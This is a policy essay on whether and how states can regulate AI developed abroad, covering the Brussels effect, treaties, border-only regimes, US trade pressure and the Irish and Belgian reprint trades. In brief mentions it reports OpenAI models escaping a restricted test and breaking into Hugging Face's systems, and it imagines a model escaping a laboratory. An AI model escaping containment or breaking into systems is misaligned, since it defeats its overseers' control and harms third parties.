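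Siegmann and Anderljung thought the countries most likely to copy the EU's AI rules were those that trade heavily with the EU and have no large AI companies to object. They did not expect the US federal government to follow, though they thought some American states might. South Korea and New York have since passed AI laws, but similarities to the EU's rules don't prove copying, since governments often respond to the same problem in similar ways.

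A country that copies the AI Act still has to enforce it against developers abroad. Accepting European approval would be less work. New Zealand recognises the EU's CE mark, which shows that a product meets European safety rules, in its own regulations, so marked products need no further checks. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that such recognition also makes the EU's rules more likely to spread, because companies that comply with them can then sell in more than one market.

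### The legitimacy objection

Critics object that the Brussels effect subjects people to rules that neither they nor their representatives chose. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) accuse Bradford of treating companies' compliance as proof that European values deserve to govern other societies. They argue that Meta and Google follow EU rules because breaking them is expensive, and that this compliance gives the rules no authority over anyone else. They see the export of European law as a repeat of Europe's old claim that its values are universal.

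Mei and Broyde's description of Bradford is only partly fair. She writes that companies are "validating" the EU's agenda, but she explains the companies' behaviour by market size and cost, as Mei and Broyde do. Frankenreiter also quotes passages in which Bradford concedes much of the objection. She accepts that the effect can prevent foreign governments from giving their citizens the rules they voted for, and that many consumers in developing countries would probably strike a different balance between safety and price. She responds that the local rules may be too weak or badly enforced. In the United States, she argues, European rules can offset the influence of business over politics.

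Frankenreiter concludes that whether the Brussels effect serves people in other countries depends on how well each country's politics works. If a legislature fails to protect consumers because companies have captured it, an imported rule may give people something closer to what they want. But the imported rule overrides voters' decision if they considered a strict rule and rejected it. Bradford's defence is therefore stronger for countries with no AI rules than for those that have deliberately chosen lighter ones.

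The objection is also weak when a company applies the rule abroad to please its customers there. It is stronger when the company does so only because a second version is too expensive, since both the company and its foreign customers might have preferred the local standard. This is most likely with rules on training, which are the hardest to apply in only one market. Frankenreiter found that most American websites could treat European and American users differently, which by the same reasoning is good for American self-government, though not for Americans who wanted Europe's protections.

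### Relying on a law that another government can delay

Bradford's theory also depends on the EU staying strict. Most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this part of the Act to have some of the strongest influence abroad, especially on medical devices and some software that manages workers. American pressure could delay the rules further or weaken them.

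The delay doesn't refute the theory, which applies only where standards are strict. But if AI companies behave as websites did under the GDPR, most will change their products only when the rules take effect. A country outside the EU that relies on those rules must then wait as long as Europeans do, and it has no vote on the rules or the delay.

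## The case for treaties

A country that negotiates a treaty has a say in the rules. Supporters also argue that a treaty can oblige the developer's own government to help with enforcement, while market-access conditions leave that government free to do nothing or even to take the developer's side.

### The argument, step by step

The argument for treaties begins with the fact that only American officials can search an American laboratory or order it to stop a training run. The European Commission can threaten to shut a developer out of the EU, but this works only on a developer that wants European customers, and mostly after it has offered them a model. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear how European enforcement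 applied to the breach, since the AI Act generally exempts testing before release.

The next premise is that a government will use this power for foreigners only if it gains something. A rule burdens the country's own firms, while much of the benefit goes to people who don't vote there. This was truer of reprinting than of AI. A cheap Dublin edition didn't harm readers in Dublin, but a model that helps hackers threatens Americans too. California and New York have passed AI safety laws without a treaty. The premise holds better for copyright, and for faults that mainly affect users abroad.

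Even a government that wants stricter rules has to think about its competitors. Suppose two countries host all the leading developers. A strict rule costs the country that adopts it 4, but it reduces a shared danger, and that reduction is worth 3 to each country. If only one country adopts the rule, business worth 2 also moves to the other. The table shows the net result for one of the countries.

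| This country's choice | The other country is strict | The other country is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 |
| Lax | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 |

Each country does better by staying lax, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 although both would prefer 2. A treaty could get them to 2 if each trusted the other to keep it. But each would still be tempted to cheat after signing, because a country that cheats while the other complies gets 5. The treaty therefore also needs a way to detect and penalize cheating.

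Most countries host no leading developer and don't appear in the table. They would gain from strict rules but have no laboratories to restrain in exchange, so they have to offer something else, such as easier access to their markets or recognition of the producer state's safety tests.

Not every AI rule needs a treaty. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas on criteria that include whether harm crosses borders and whether firms can escape a rule by moving. It finds strong benefits from international rules on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management and the oversight of companies that supply computing power. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, bias and the sources of training data. On this analysis, the case for a treaty is stronger for dangerous capabilities than for what developers may train on.

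### Four kinds of bargain

Under reciprocity, a state protects foreigners only if their state does the same for its people. For example, the United States might agree to investigate South Korean complaints about American developers if South Korea investigated American complaints about Korean developers. Either government would need little more than a law and a list of qualifying countries. But reciprocity works only between countries that both have something to protect, and Kenya could offer the United States very little in such a deal.

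National treatment requires a state to give foreigners whatever protection it gives its own nationals. The Berne Convention of 1886, the main copyright treaty, relies on this principle. If American law made developers pay American authors for training on their books, British authors would have the same right, but they would have none if American authors had none. The principle doesn't require the developer's state to raise its standards, so the laxest country keeps its advantage.

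A treaty on common minimum standards, such as the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), requires the producer's state to raise its standards if they fall below the minimum. An AI version might oblige every member to make its developers test models before release and report serious incidents, with penalties for those that don't. This design addresses the problem in the table most directly, but it also requires the most from the producer's state, which has to pass the laws, hire the inspectors and punish companies it may regard as national champions.

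The remaining design penalizes countries that stay out by having members restrict trade with them. In the example above, suppose a strict country stops buying from a lax one, which lowers the lax country's payoff by 4. Staying lax now gives it 5 − 4 = 1, less than the 2 it would get by joining. However, the penalty doesn't help start the treaty. A country that joins while the other stays out still gets −3 at best, so each may wait for the other to join first.

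### How the Montreal Protocol treated outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, because they were destroying the ozone layer. Its negotiators feared that factories would move to countries that hadn't joined. Article 4 therefore banned CFC imports from non-members starting in January 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in January 1993. A ban on importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, followed in 1993.

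To ensure that the Protocol started with enough members, the negotiators also required at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, to ratify it before it could take effect. It met that threshold in time to enter into force on 1 January 1989, so any country still outside on that date faced exclusion from most of the world market.

South Korea had been expanding its own CFC production, but it also exported refrigerators, cars and electronics to members. It joined in 1992, and the trade clause is the usual explanation. Taiwan could not join because most states did not recognise it, but it adopted the Protocol's limits. The clause allowed members to exempt outsiders that showed they were complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, but only after members had agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs, so the threat to trade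 does not fully explain why countries joined. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

The Montreal Protocol's first import ban took effect a little over two years after the signing, and South Korea joined about two years after that. It helped that a few large chemical companies made most of the CFC supply, that some of them were developing substitutes they hoped to sell, and that customs officers could inspect refrigerators.

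Under the Protocol, members also had to consider banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that such a ban was not feasible. An AI treaty would face a similar difficulty with a foreign company's software or drug design, which may show no sign of the model that helped to produce it.

A bigger difference is that the Montreal Protocol's early members made and used most of the world's CFCs, so outsiders had more to lose from a trade ban than members did. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI treaty, members that refused to trade with them would lose access to most of the best models.

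A treaty that included the United States might be able to impose a stronger penalty on countries that stayed out by restricting their access to chips, since American companies design the most advanced ones. Washington already restricts sales of these chips to China, though not to get it to join any agreement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of even the chips it could still buy under licence, as it tried to build its own supply. Bessent thought China was many years behind, but a country that expects to make its own chips has less reason to accept a treaty to buy foreign ones.

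### The Council of Europe convention

In May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the only binding international treaty devoted to AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* notes that eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations.

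The convention sets common minimum standards in very general terms. Members must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide for transparency, accountability and privacy, give people a way to challenge violations, and have a system for assessing and reducing risks.

States have a looser duty concerning private companies. They must address the risks these companies create, but can either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three choices so far. Norway will apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, and only for companies that supply or use AI systems in the Union, so the convention gives it no new power over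 a laboratory in California.

The convention also exempts national security activities. It exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy, and much of the training process falls under this second exemption. Members report to one another on what they have done, but no court or inspectorate can punish a state that does too little.

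None of this binds anyone yet, because the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and a further wait of at least three months. In late October 2026 the database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, two years after the convention was adopted. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from members.

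Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the convention can take effect without the states that matter most to the industry. The EU, Andorra, San Marino, Iceland and Uruguay could bring it into force by ratifying it, without any leading developer having to change anything. If the United States ratified, it could still choose the looser option for private companies and argue that its existing laws were enough.

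### The diplomacy of late 2026

According to Uuk's summary of a November 2026 Financial Times report, the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact, hoping that the midterm elections had weakened President Trump. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the EU was working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening in the new Congress, where Democrats had won both chambers, but expected progress to take time. Congress would have to override a veto to pass domestic AI laws without the president's support, and it cannot negotiate treaties itself.

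The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. In September António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, asked the UN General Assembly for global rules. The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026) reports that he wants the UN to play a central role through a planned Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A dialogue has no authority over developers, and a monitoring body can inspect a laboratory only with the permission of the developer or its government.

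Canada's proposal is more specific. Evan Solomon, its AI minister, has discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. He wants the board to evaluate models before their release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney has suggested basing it on the Financial Stability Board. The proposed board doesn't exist yet. On 3 December, Karadeglija reported Solomon's view that countries needed to set it up very quickly (*AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

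The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its recommendations don't bind them. In a 2026 statement, the FSB reported that its chair, Andrew Bailey, had called on governments to support the safe release of the most advanced AI models, which he had no power to require. If Canada's board worked the same way, developers could still release models it advised against. Its evaluations would have more effect if members agreed in advance to keep models with bad evaluations off their markets, or if the United States made a good evaluation a legal condition of release.

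The board would at least be quick to create, because it would have no legal force. G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, during the financial crisis, without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty.

Others want a treaty that goes much further. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, asked a Canadian parliamentary committee to support an international agreement that would restrict and monitor steps towards superintelligence, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Such a treaty would cover training and research inside laboratories, which the Council of Europe convention largely does not, but it would need active help from the states where those laboratories are.

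### Will the main producer states join?

The United States shows little interest in general rules. At talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Even a more willing president would usually need the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty.

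The two governments have nevertheless made narrower deals. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. These agreements concern dangers each government sees in the other's behaviour. As reported, neither requires a developer to change a model it sells to anyone else.

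Governments would find it harder to agree on verification than on principles. Large training runs need data centres full of chips, which are easier to find than a few researchers with laptops. This is one reason to involve the companies that supply computing power. But inspectors would also have to learn what the computers were doing. Bessent described the American laboratories' lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that thinks this way will be reluctant to let foreign inspectors, especially Chinese ones, examine its best systems.

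States can obey the wording of a treaty and still defeat its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a missile that travelled along an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, so it did not break the ban. The Soviets agreed to a better definition only in 1979. A treaty that covered models trained with more than a certain amount of computation would encourage similar workarounds, and twelve years would be far too long to wait to correct it.

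Under the Montreal Protocol, members could vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered, and the result bound every member without a new round of ratifications. In 1990 they used this procedure to turn a planned 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000. An AI treaty could let members revise its tests and thresholds in the same way, though governments that distrust each other may not want to be outvoted on a technology they consider vital to their security.

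Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, doubt that governments will get this far. They argue that states use AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property to help their own industries, while companies try to influence the rules in their favour. States then have to choose between two risks. Companies can move to the most lenient place if rules differ, but they face conflicting demands if each state applies its own rules to everyone who enters its market. They expect this to produce some agreements among clubs of countries with similar interests, but think the high stakes and differing interests will push states towards isolation.

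The events of late 2026 fit this prediction fairly well. The United States and China agreed on a few shared dangers in the same months that Washington rejected global regulation and tightened its chip restrictions. But a few months of diplomacy are weak evidence about the long run, and the Montreal Protocol also began without China, India or South Korea. It did include the United States and the European Community from the start, and they were home to most of the companies it needed to restrain. A club of AI-using countries would lack that advantage. Its members could agree on what to demand from developers and enforce it together at their borders, but they would still rely on market access for leverage.

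## The case for stopping at the border

A state that can't get a treaty could leave the regulation of training to the country where it happens, and regulate only what people at home do with the finished model. Supporters of this view argue that rules about foreign training do more harm than good to the state that makes them, and they can hold this view even if they think training is harmful.

In a consultation on copyright and AI, the British government wrote that it wanted to encourage developers operating in Britain to follow British law on training "even if their models are trained in other countries". It asked for views on this but made no recommendation, according to the law firm Bristows in *Training AI models and extraterritorial application of copyright rules*.

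Noam Shemtov of Queen Mary University of London argues in *Against Extraterritorial Reach* (2026) that Britain should not extend its copyright law to AI training done overseas. Copyright has always been territorial, and he thinks the EU's attempt to export its copyright standards by putting conditions on market entry has an uncertain legal basis and may not work. He also expects that extending British law overseas would discourage investment in Britain and limit British access to advanced models. Shemtov writes about copyright, but other scholars make similar arguments about extraterritorial rules in general.

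### Respect for other states' choices

Comity is the restraint that states show when their laws would interfere with another state's. Japan and Singapore have broad exceptions that let developers copy copyrighted works to train models, while Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research. If Britain applied its own rule to a model trained in Tokyo, it would penalise the developer for something that Japan's parliament had decided to allow.

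But comity is voluntary. Customary international law has no rule for deciding which state's claim comes first when several want to regulate the same conduct, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*. Rättzén (2024) writes in *Location Is All You Need* that a state faces no formal penalty for ignoring foreign interests, but expects other consequences, such as foreign courts refusing to recognise its judgments.

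In *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, Criddle (2024) argues that the law is stricter than this. International law gives every people the right to decide which laws govern it, and he thinks a state violates this right when it imposes rules on foreigners who have not freely accepted them. His examples include the EU's rules on data and AI, and American competition law, which restricts how firms in Africa, Asia and Latin America set their prices. He makes an exception for rules that the foreigners' own people has accepted, for instance in a treaty, so on his view a country could enforce a shared AI standard against foreign developers but not one it had adopted alone.

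Supporters of market-access rules reply that people in the importing country also have a right to govern themselves, including by deciding what companies may sell to them. When American officials attacked the EU's digital rules in December 2025, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, answered that the rules were "democratically adopted" (TMTPost's *U.S. Threatens to Use 'Every Tool' Against EU Digital Tax*). Market-access rules bind only developers that choose to enter the market, so a Californian company can keep its methods if it gives up its European customers.

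That choice is hard when the market is as large as the EU's, and the Brussels effect may then extend the European rule to Americans and Brazilians. Criddle's objection is therefore more serious for the EU than for New Zealand, which could hardly impose a training rule on anyone. Shemtov's worry about losing access matters more for a smaller market such as Britain.

### One training run, several laws

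Developers usually train a leading model once and sell it in many countries. Suppose a developer trains one in the United States. The EU wants the developer to leave out works whose owners have objected, and Brazil wants it to pay for the works it uses. These laws don't contradict each other, so the developer can satisfy both by leaving out the disputed works and paying for the rest, though this takes more work. Rättzén describes a Brazilian bill that would apply to developers anywhere who intend to sell in Brazil, but he finds it unclear whether the duty to pay would extend to training abroad.

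A true conflict would arise if one country required the developer to keep its training data for inspectors and another required it to delete the data once training was finished. Such conflicts are probably less common than rules that add to a developer's obligations but can all be met in a single training run.

National rules on training can do harm even when they don't conflict. In Rättzén's best case, developers build one model to the strictest standard among their larger markets, and everyone gets a model that may be less capable because it was trained on less data. In his worst case, developers abandon some countries, whose businesses must then compete without the latest AI. Rules on outputs cause fewer of these problems, since developers can usually comply with them country by country.

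### Rules that no court will enforce

Supporters of stopping at the border also argue that a state should not make rules it can't enforce. Clearview's unpaid fines are one example of failed enforcement, and Rättzén gives an older one. In 2000 a Paris court ordered the American company Yahoo to take down pages offering Nazi memorabilia, which French law prohibited. The next year a federal court in California refused to enforce the order because it violated the American right to free speech, though an appeals court later dismissed the case on other grounds.

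The Yahoo case is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2001, less than eight months after the first French order, Yahoo banned most Nazi memorabilia from its auctions worldwide. The company denied that the order was the reason, and it had also faced criticism in the United States. But unlike Clearview, it had a French subsidiary and a reputation to protect. A rule that no foreign court will enforce may still influence a company that cares about its standing in the country that made the rule.

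### What a purely domestic regime would contain

Suppose an English hospital uses an American model to decide which patients to see first. A domestic law could require the hospital to test the model on its own patients' records, have a doctor review any decision to delay treatment, and report serious errors. None of these duties depends on where or how the developer trained the model. If the hospital can't meet them with one model, it has to choose another, which puts some pressure on developers to supply better information.

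The law could also make someone liable for what the model produces. A patient harmed by a bad decision could sue the hospital, which might recover the money under its contract with the developer. If people use a chatbot directly, the law could make the developer liable for harm to users in Britain. Victims would still have to prove what went wrong, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

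Liability for outputs gives authors much less than a rule on training would. A newspaper can sue if a chatbot reproduces its article, but Rättzén expects the vast majority of outputs not to resemble any training work closely enough to infringe copyright. Authors worry most that people will use the model instead of buying their work, and that can happen without the model copying a sentence. An English court has also held that a model trained abroad doesn't infringe when deployed in Britain unless it stores or reproduces the works, according to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*.

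The state can also use public procurement. A health ministry could refuse to buy any model unless the developer disclosed its test results and the sources of its training data. The demand concerns training done abroad, but the ministry makes it as a customer. A developer that refuses loses a contract but can still sell to everyone else, so its government has less to object to. The ministry needs several suppliers to choose from, or it may have to accept whatever terms the developer offers.

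The table gives some examples of what these tools could do and what they would miss.

| Harm | What a domestic regime could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's model misjudges patients | Require tests and review by doctors; make the hospital pay damages | Faults that the hospital's own tests don't reveal |
| A developer abroad copies British books for training | Let authors sue over outputs that reproduce their books | The copying itself, and sales lost to outputs that don't resemble the books |
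| A chatbot gives a British user dangerous advice | Make the developer liable | Developers with no assets that a court can reach |
| Criminals abroad use a model to attack British computers | Require network owners to improve their defences | The model's abilities and the developer's control over who uses it |
| A model escapes from a foreign laboratory during testing | Respond once the damage reaches Britain | The developer's precautions before and during the test |

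The regime works best when a local business stands between the model and the person it might harm. It does little about the cases in the last two rows, where no British firm has chosen to use the model and the damage may be severe before any British authority can act. Stopping at the border is therefore a more reasonable policy for an unreliable hospital tool than for a model that can break into computers by itself.

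### The fairness objection

A rule on training that stops at the border applies only to developers who train at home. Suppose a British developer and an American one each spend £100 million training similar models, and Britain requires payments to authors that would add £20 million to the cost of training there. The British developer spends £120 million and competes in London with a rival that spent £100 million. It can complain to the government, or it can move its training to Virginia, in which case the authors get nothing from either company.

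Britain could remove the unfairness by demanding £20 million from anyone who sells a model there. But if the American company expects to make only £15 million in Britain, it will leave. The government then has to choose between its developers, who want equal treatment, and its other businesses, which want the American model.

Some people respond by asking for a looser rule at home. In *UK Creatives Should Back AI Training at Home, Says Law Professor* (Jackson, 2025), intellectual property lecturer Andres Guadamuz argues that British copyright law prevents AI training in Britain and that reform could give creative workers both control and a chance of payment. OpenAI has argued the developers' side to the US patent office, warning that copyright barriers could drive innovation to countries with looser rules. A government that hears this from both sides will find it hard to keep a strict domestic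 rule.

The evidence that developers move is thin. Rättzén had seen no shift of training to more permissive countries by 2024, although companies that already work in such places have no need to move. The objection also matters less where few firms train models from scratch. Many British developers adapt foreign models, so a training rule that stops at the border affects them little. Rules on outputs and deployers largely avoid the problem because they can treat British and American models alike.

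### American pressure on foreign digital rules

A state that regulates foreign developers may also have to deal with their government. Washington now defends its technology companies abroad much as Congress once protected American reprinters of British books. Most of the rules it has attacked in 2025 and 2026 concern competition, online content or tax, but those attacks show how it might respond to AI rules.

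The US government's main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it retaliate against foreign practices it considers unfair. On 5 September 2025, after the EU fined Google almost €3 billion over its advertising business, President Trump threatened an investigation that could lead to tariffs (Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens Trade Actions After EU Fines Google Over Ads* (2025)). In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European services. The office named Siemens and Spotify among the possible targets (Bloomberg News' *US Threatens to Strike Back Against EU Firms for Digital Tax*). The warning also applied to any other country that followed an "EU-style strategy" (MacRumors' *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025)).

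The threats grew in 2026. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported in June that Trump had threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services. On 23 July the EU imposed its €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest platforms. The next day, Trump announced that the United States would open a formal investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He said the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that he expected a substantial tariff. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* noted that a new investigation would take months and that Trump had carried out some earlier tariff threats but retreated from others.

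Washington has acted less often. In July 2025 it opened a Section 301 investigation of Brazil that includes digital trade (USTR (2025)). In December 2025 it barred five Europeans from entering the United States over the regulation of online content, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. In July 2026 it imposed tariffs of at least 10% on about 60 trading partners, including the EU, but the stated reason was forced labour. In November it proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026)). That proposal rests on findings about excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies (USTR (2026)). American officials could still use these tariffs as leverage over digital rules.

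Pressure of this kind can work quickly. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU has given up less. In a joint statement that August, it confirmed that it would not charge large internet companies fees for using European networks. By April 2026 the Commission was also discussing the DMA with American officials, "really for the first time ever" according to the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, but the talks didn't stop the July fine. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, sets out grounds for retaliation in case the talks fail.

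An AI rule that changed because of American pressure is harder to find. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, but European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards firms needed were late. The drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also removed references to Recital 106, the passage about copyright and foreign training. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) quotes the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais, who thought the removal was prudent because the law was uncertain.

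The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, nine days after Trump's latest threat. The AI Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 developers, and by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen.

This record weakens the argument that a state can avoid conflict with the United States by stopping at the border. The DMA regulates how platforms treat users and businesses in Europe, and a digital services tax falls on revenue earned in the country that charges it. The US government attacked both, even though they are largely domestic rules. A state that gave up regulating foreign training might avoid one dispute, but it could still expect threats whenever its domestic rules cost American companies a lot of money.

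### When the producer's state cuts off supply

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 widely that same week, responded by disabling both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls Washington's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

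The government cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but argued that the flaw was too minor to justify withdrawing the model. In late June the Commerce Department allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again (Fortune (2026)). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after the order (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

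The American order changed a developer's behaviour within hours, because Anthropic's staff, offices and bank accounts are under American jurisdiction.

The episode complicates the argument about access for countries that import models. Users lost Fable 5 whether their governments regulated AI strictly or hardly at all, so light regulation doesn't guarantee supply. Nothing suggests that Washington was punishing any country for its AI rules. But it now has a tested way to cut off foreign users, and a government that depends on American models may consider that before fining an American developer.

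The next order could be harder on foreigners. In June, Americans lost access to the models too, which gave Washington a reason to settle the matter quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could keep serving Americans while cutting off everyone else.

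A domestic regime could at least reduce the damage. Cornelißen recommends that European businesses treat the loss of a model as a separate risk and practise switching to a second supplier or to a model they run themselves. A government could require hospitals, banks and power companies to do this without demanding anything of a foreign developer.

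## Did border bans or treaties end the Irish and Belgian reprint trades?

A state that regulates only what happens at home can still ban a foreign product at the border. Britain banned reprints from Dublin in 1739, and France banned reprints from Brussels in the first half of the 19th century. Neither ban stopped the printers, who had customers elsewhere. Both trades ended only after reprinting became illegal where the printers worked.

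### Why Dublin could reprint London's books

Eighteenth-century Ireland shared a king with Britain but had its own parliament, which never passed a copyright law. Britain's copyright law, the Statute of Anne, covered only Great Britain. A Dublin printer could therefore buy one copy of a new London book, reprint it and sell the copies. He paid the author nothing and often used smaller pages than the London publisher, so he could charge less.

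Any other Dublin printer could copy the same book, so the first to reprint it had an advantage. In 1753 the novelist and printer Samuel Richardson complained that workmen in his London shop had passed sheets of *Sir Charles Grandison* to Dublin booksellers before he published it. The historian Edward Gibbon recalled that "the pirates of Dublin" had twice reprinted his work without his publisher's permission.

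Some of these reprints were large undertakings. Between 1788 and 1797 James Moore of Dublin reprinted the *Encyclopædia Britannica* in 18 volumes for 1,222 subscribers, at one Irish guinea a volume. If every subscriber bought the full set, he took in about 22,000 guineas.

### What the 1739 ban changed

The Statute of Anne already prohibited booksellers from importing unauthorised copies of protected books. But it exempted books in Latin, Greek and other foreign languages printed abroad, according to Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive of historical laws. The penalty was also light. An importer lost the books and paid a penny for each printed sheet, or about 19 pence for a 300-page book with 16 pages to the sheet.

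London's booksellers persuaded Parliament to pass a stricter law in 1739. It banned importing for sale a reprint of any book, in any language, that was first written and printed in Britain, and it set a much heavier fine. The law was to last seven years, but Parliament kept renewing it until 1795. By then Parliament had put the same ban into another Act.

The ban left Dublin's printers free to print the books and sell them in Ireland and America. McNally writes in *Copyright and wrong* that Dublin reprints also often reached the English market. Historians have documented cases of smuggling, but smugglers didn't publish accounts, so it is hard to say how many copies the ban kept out.

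The border ban clearly didn't stop Dublin's printers. The Irish Aesthete's *Brought to Book*, a review of Toby Barnard's history of Irish print, reports that Dublin published an average of 52 new titles a year in the 1680s and 480 by the 1790s. These figures include original works as well as reprints. But Deazley's *Commentary on Copyright Act 1801* (2008) describes a vigorous reprint trade in the 1780s and 1790s, when the ban was more than 40 years old.

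### What happened when British copyright reached Ireland

The Act of Union abolished the Irish parliament on 1 January 1801, and six months later the parliament at Westminster extended copyright to Ireland. A London publisher could now sue a Dublin printer for damages and twice his own legal costs. The fine for copying rose to three pence a sheet.

The reprint trade collapsed. Deazley cites the historian Richard Cole, who found that by the end of the century Dublin's reprinters could not survive without exports, which fell to almost nothing after the Union. In 1821 a British commission of inquiry reported that the Act had come close to "destroying the trade of publication in Ireland".

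Irish people kept buying books but now bought imported ones. Ireland imported books worth an average of £655 a year in 1782–86 and about nine times as much in 1807–11. By 1815 imports from Britain alone had reached £27,000, according to another historian, Mary Pollard. Dublin's booksellers survived as importers and London's publishers gained a market, but Irish readers no longer had their cheap editions.

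The law wasn't the only cause. Wartime paper shortages had already hurt the Dublin reprinters before 1801, according to *Charles Benson*, the Scottish Labour History Society's review of a book on the Dublin trade. Some of them might have failed even without the law.

The trade in pictures suggests that the law mattered more. The 1801 Act covered books, but Parliament didn't extend copyright in engravings to Ireland until 1836. Until then, Dublin printsellers such as McCleary lawfully copied London caricatures. They worked in the same city and during the same war as the book reprinters, although a caricature needs far less paper than a book.

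Britain solved its Irish reprint problem by bringing Irish printers under its own law, which it could do only because it had absorbed Ireland. The 1801 Act reached only the printers who stayed. Mathew Carey, a Dublin printer who had fled to Philadelphia in 1784 for political reasons, founded a firm there that specialised in reprinting British books, and the Act did not affect it.

### How Brussels came to reprint Paris

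France could no longer make laws for Brussels after Napoleon's defeat in 1814. The Belgian provinces came under William I of the Netherlands, who abolished the French publishing laws that September. His decree protected local authors but allowed anyone to copy foreign literature. The main modern account of what followed is Bulté's *Approche économique du secteur de la contrefaçon à Bruxelles (1814-1852)* (2003).

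French publishers' high prices made copying profitable. The publishers sold most novels to commercial lending libraries, which cared little about price. So they printed one or two thousand copies with wide margins and spread each story over two or three volumes, at 7 or 8 francs a volume. Brussels printers fit the text into smaller books and sold them to ordinary readers. A history of the French Revolution that cost 50 francs in Paris cost 20 from the large Brussels firms and 12.50 from a smaller one. A year of the *Revue de Paris*, a literary magazine, cost 80 francs in the original and 15 in reprint.

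William also lent more than a fifth of his million-florin fund for national industry to three Brussels printing businesses, which never repaid it. Between 1815 and 1828, the number of workers in the city's printing shops rose from 111 to 552. After Belgium became independent in 1830, it kept the right to reprint, and by 1838 Brussels had 229 presses.

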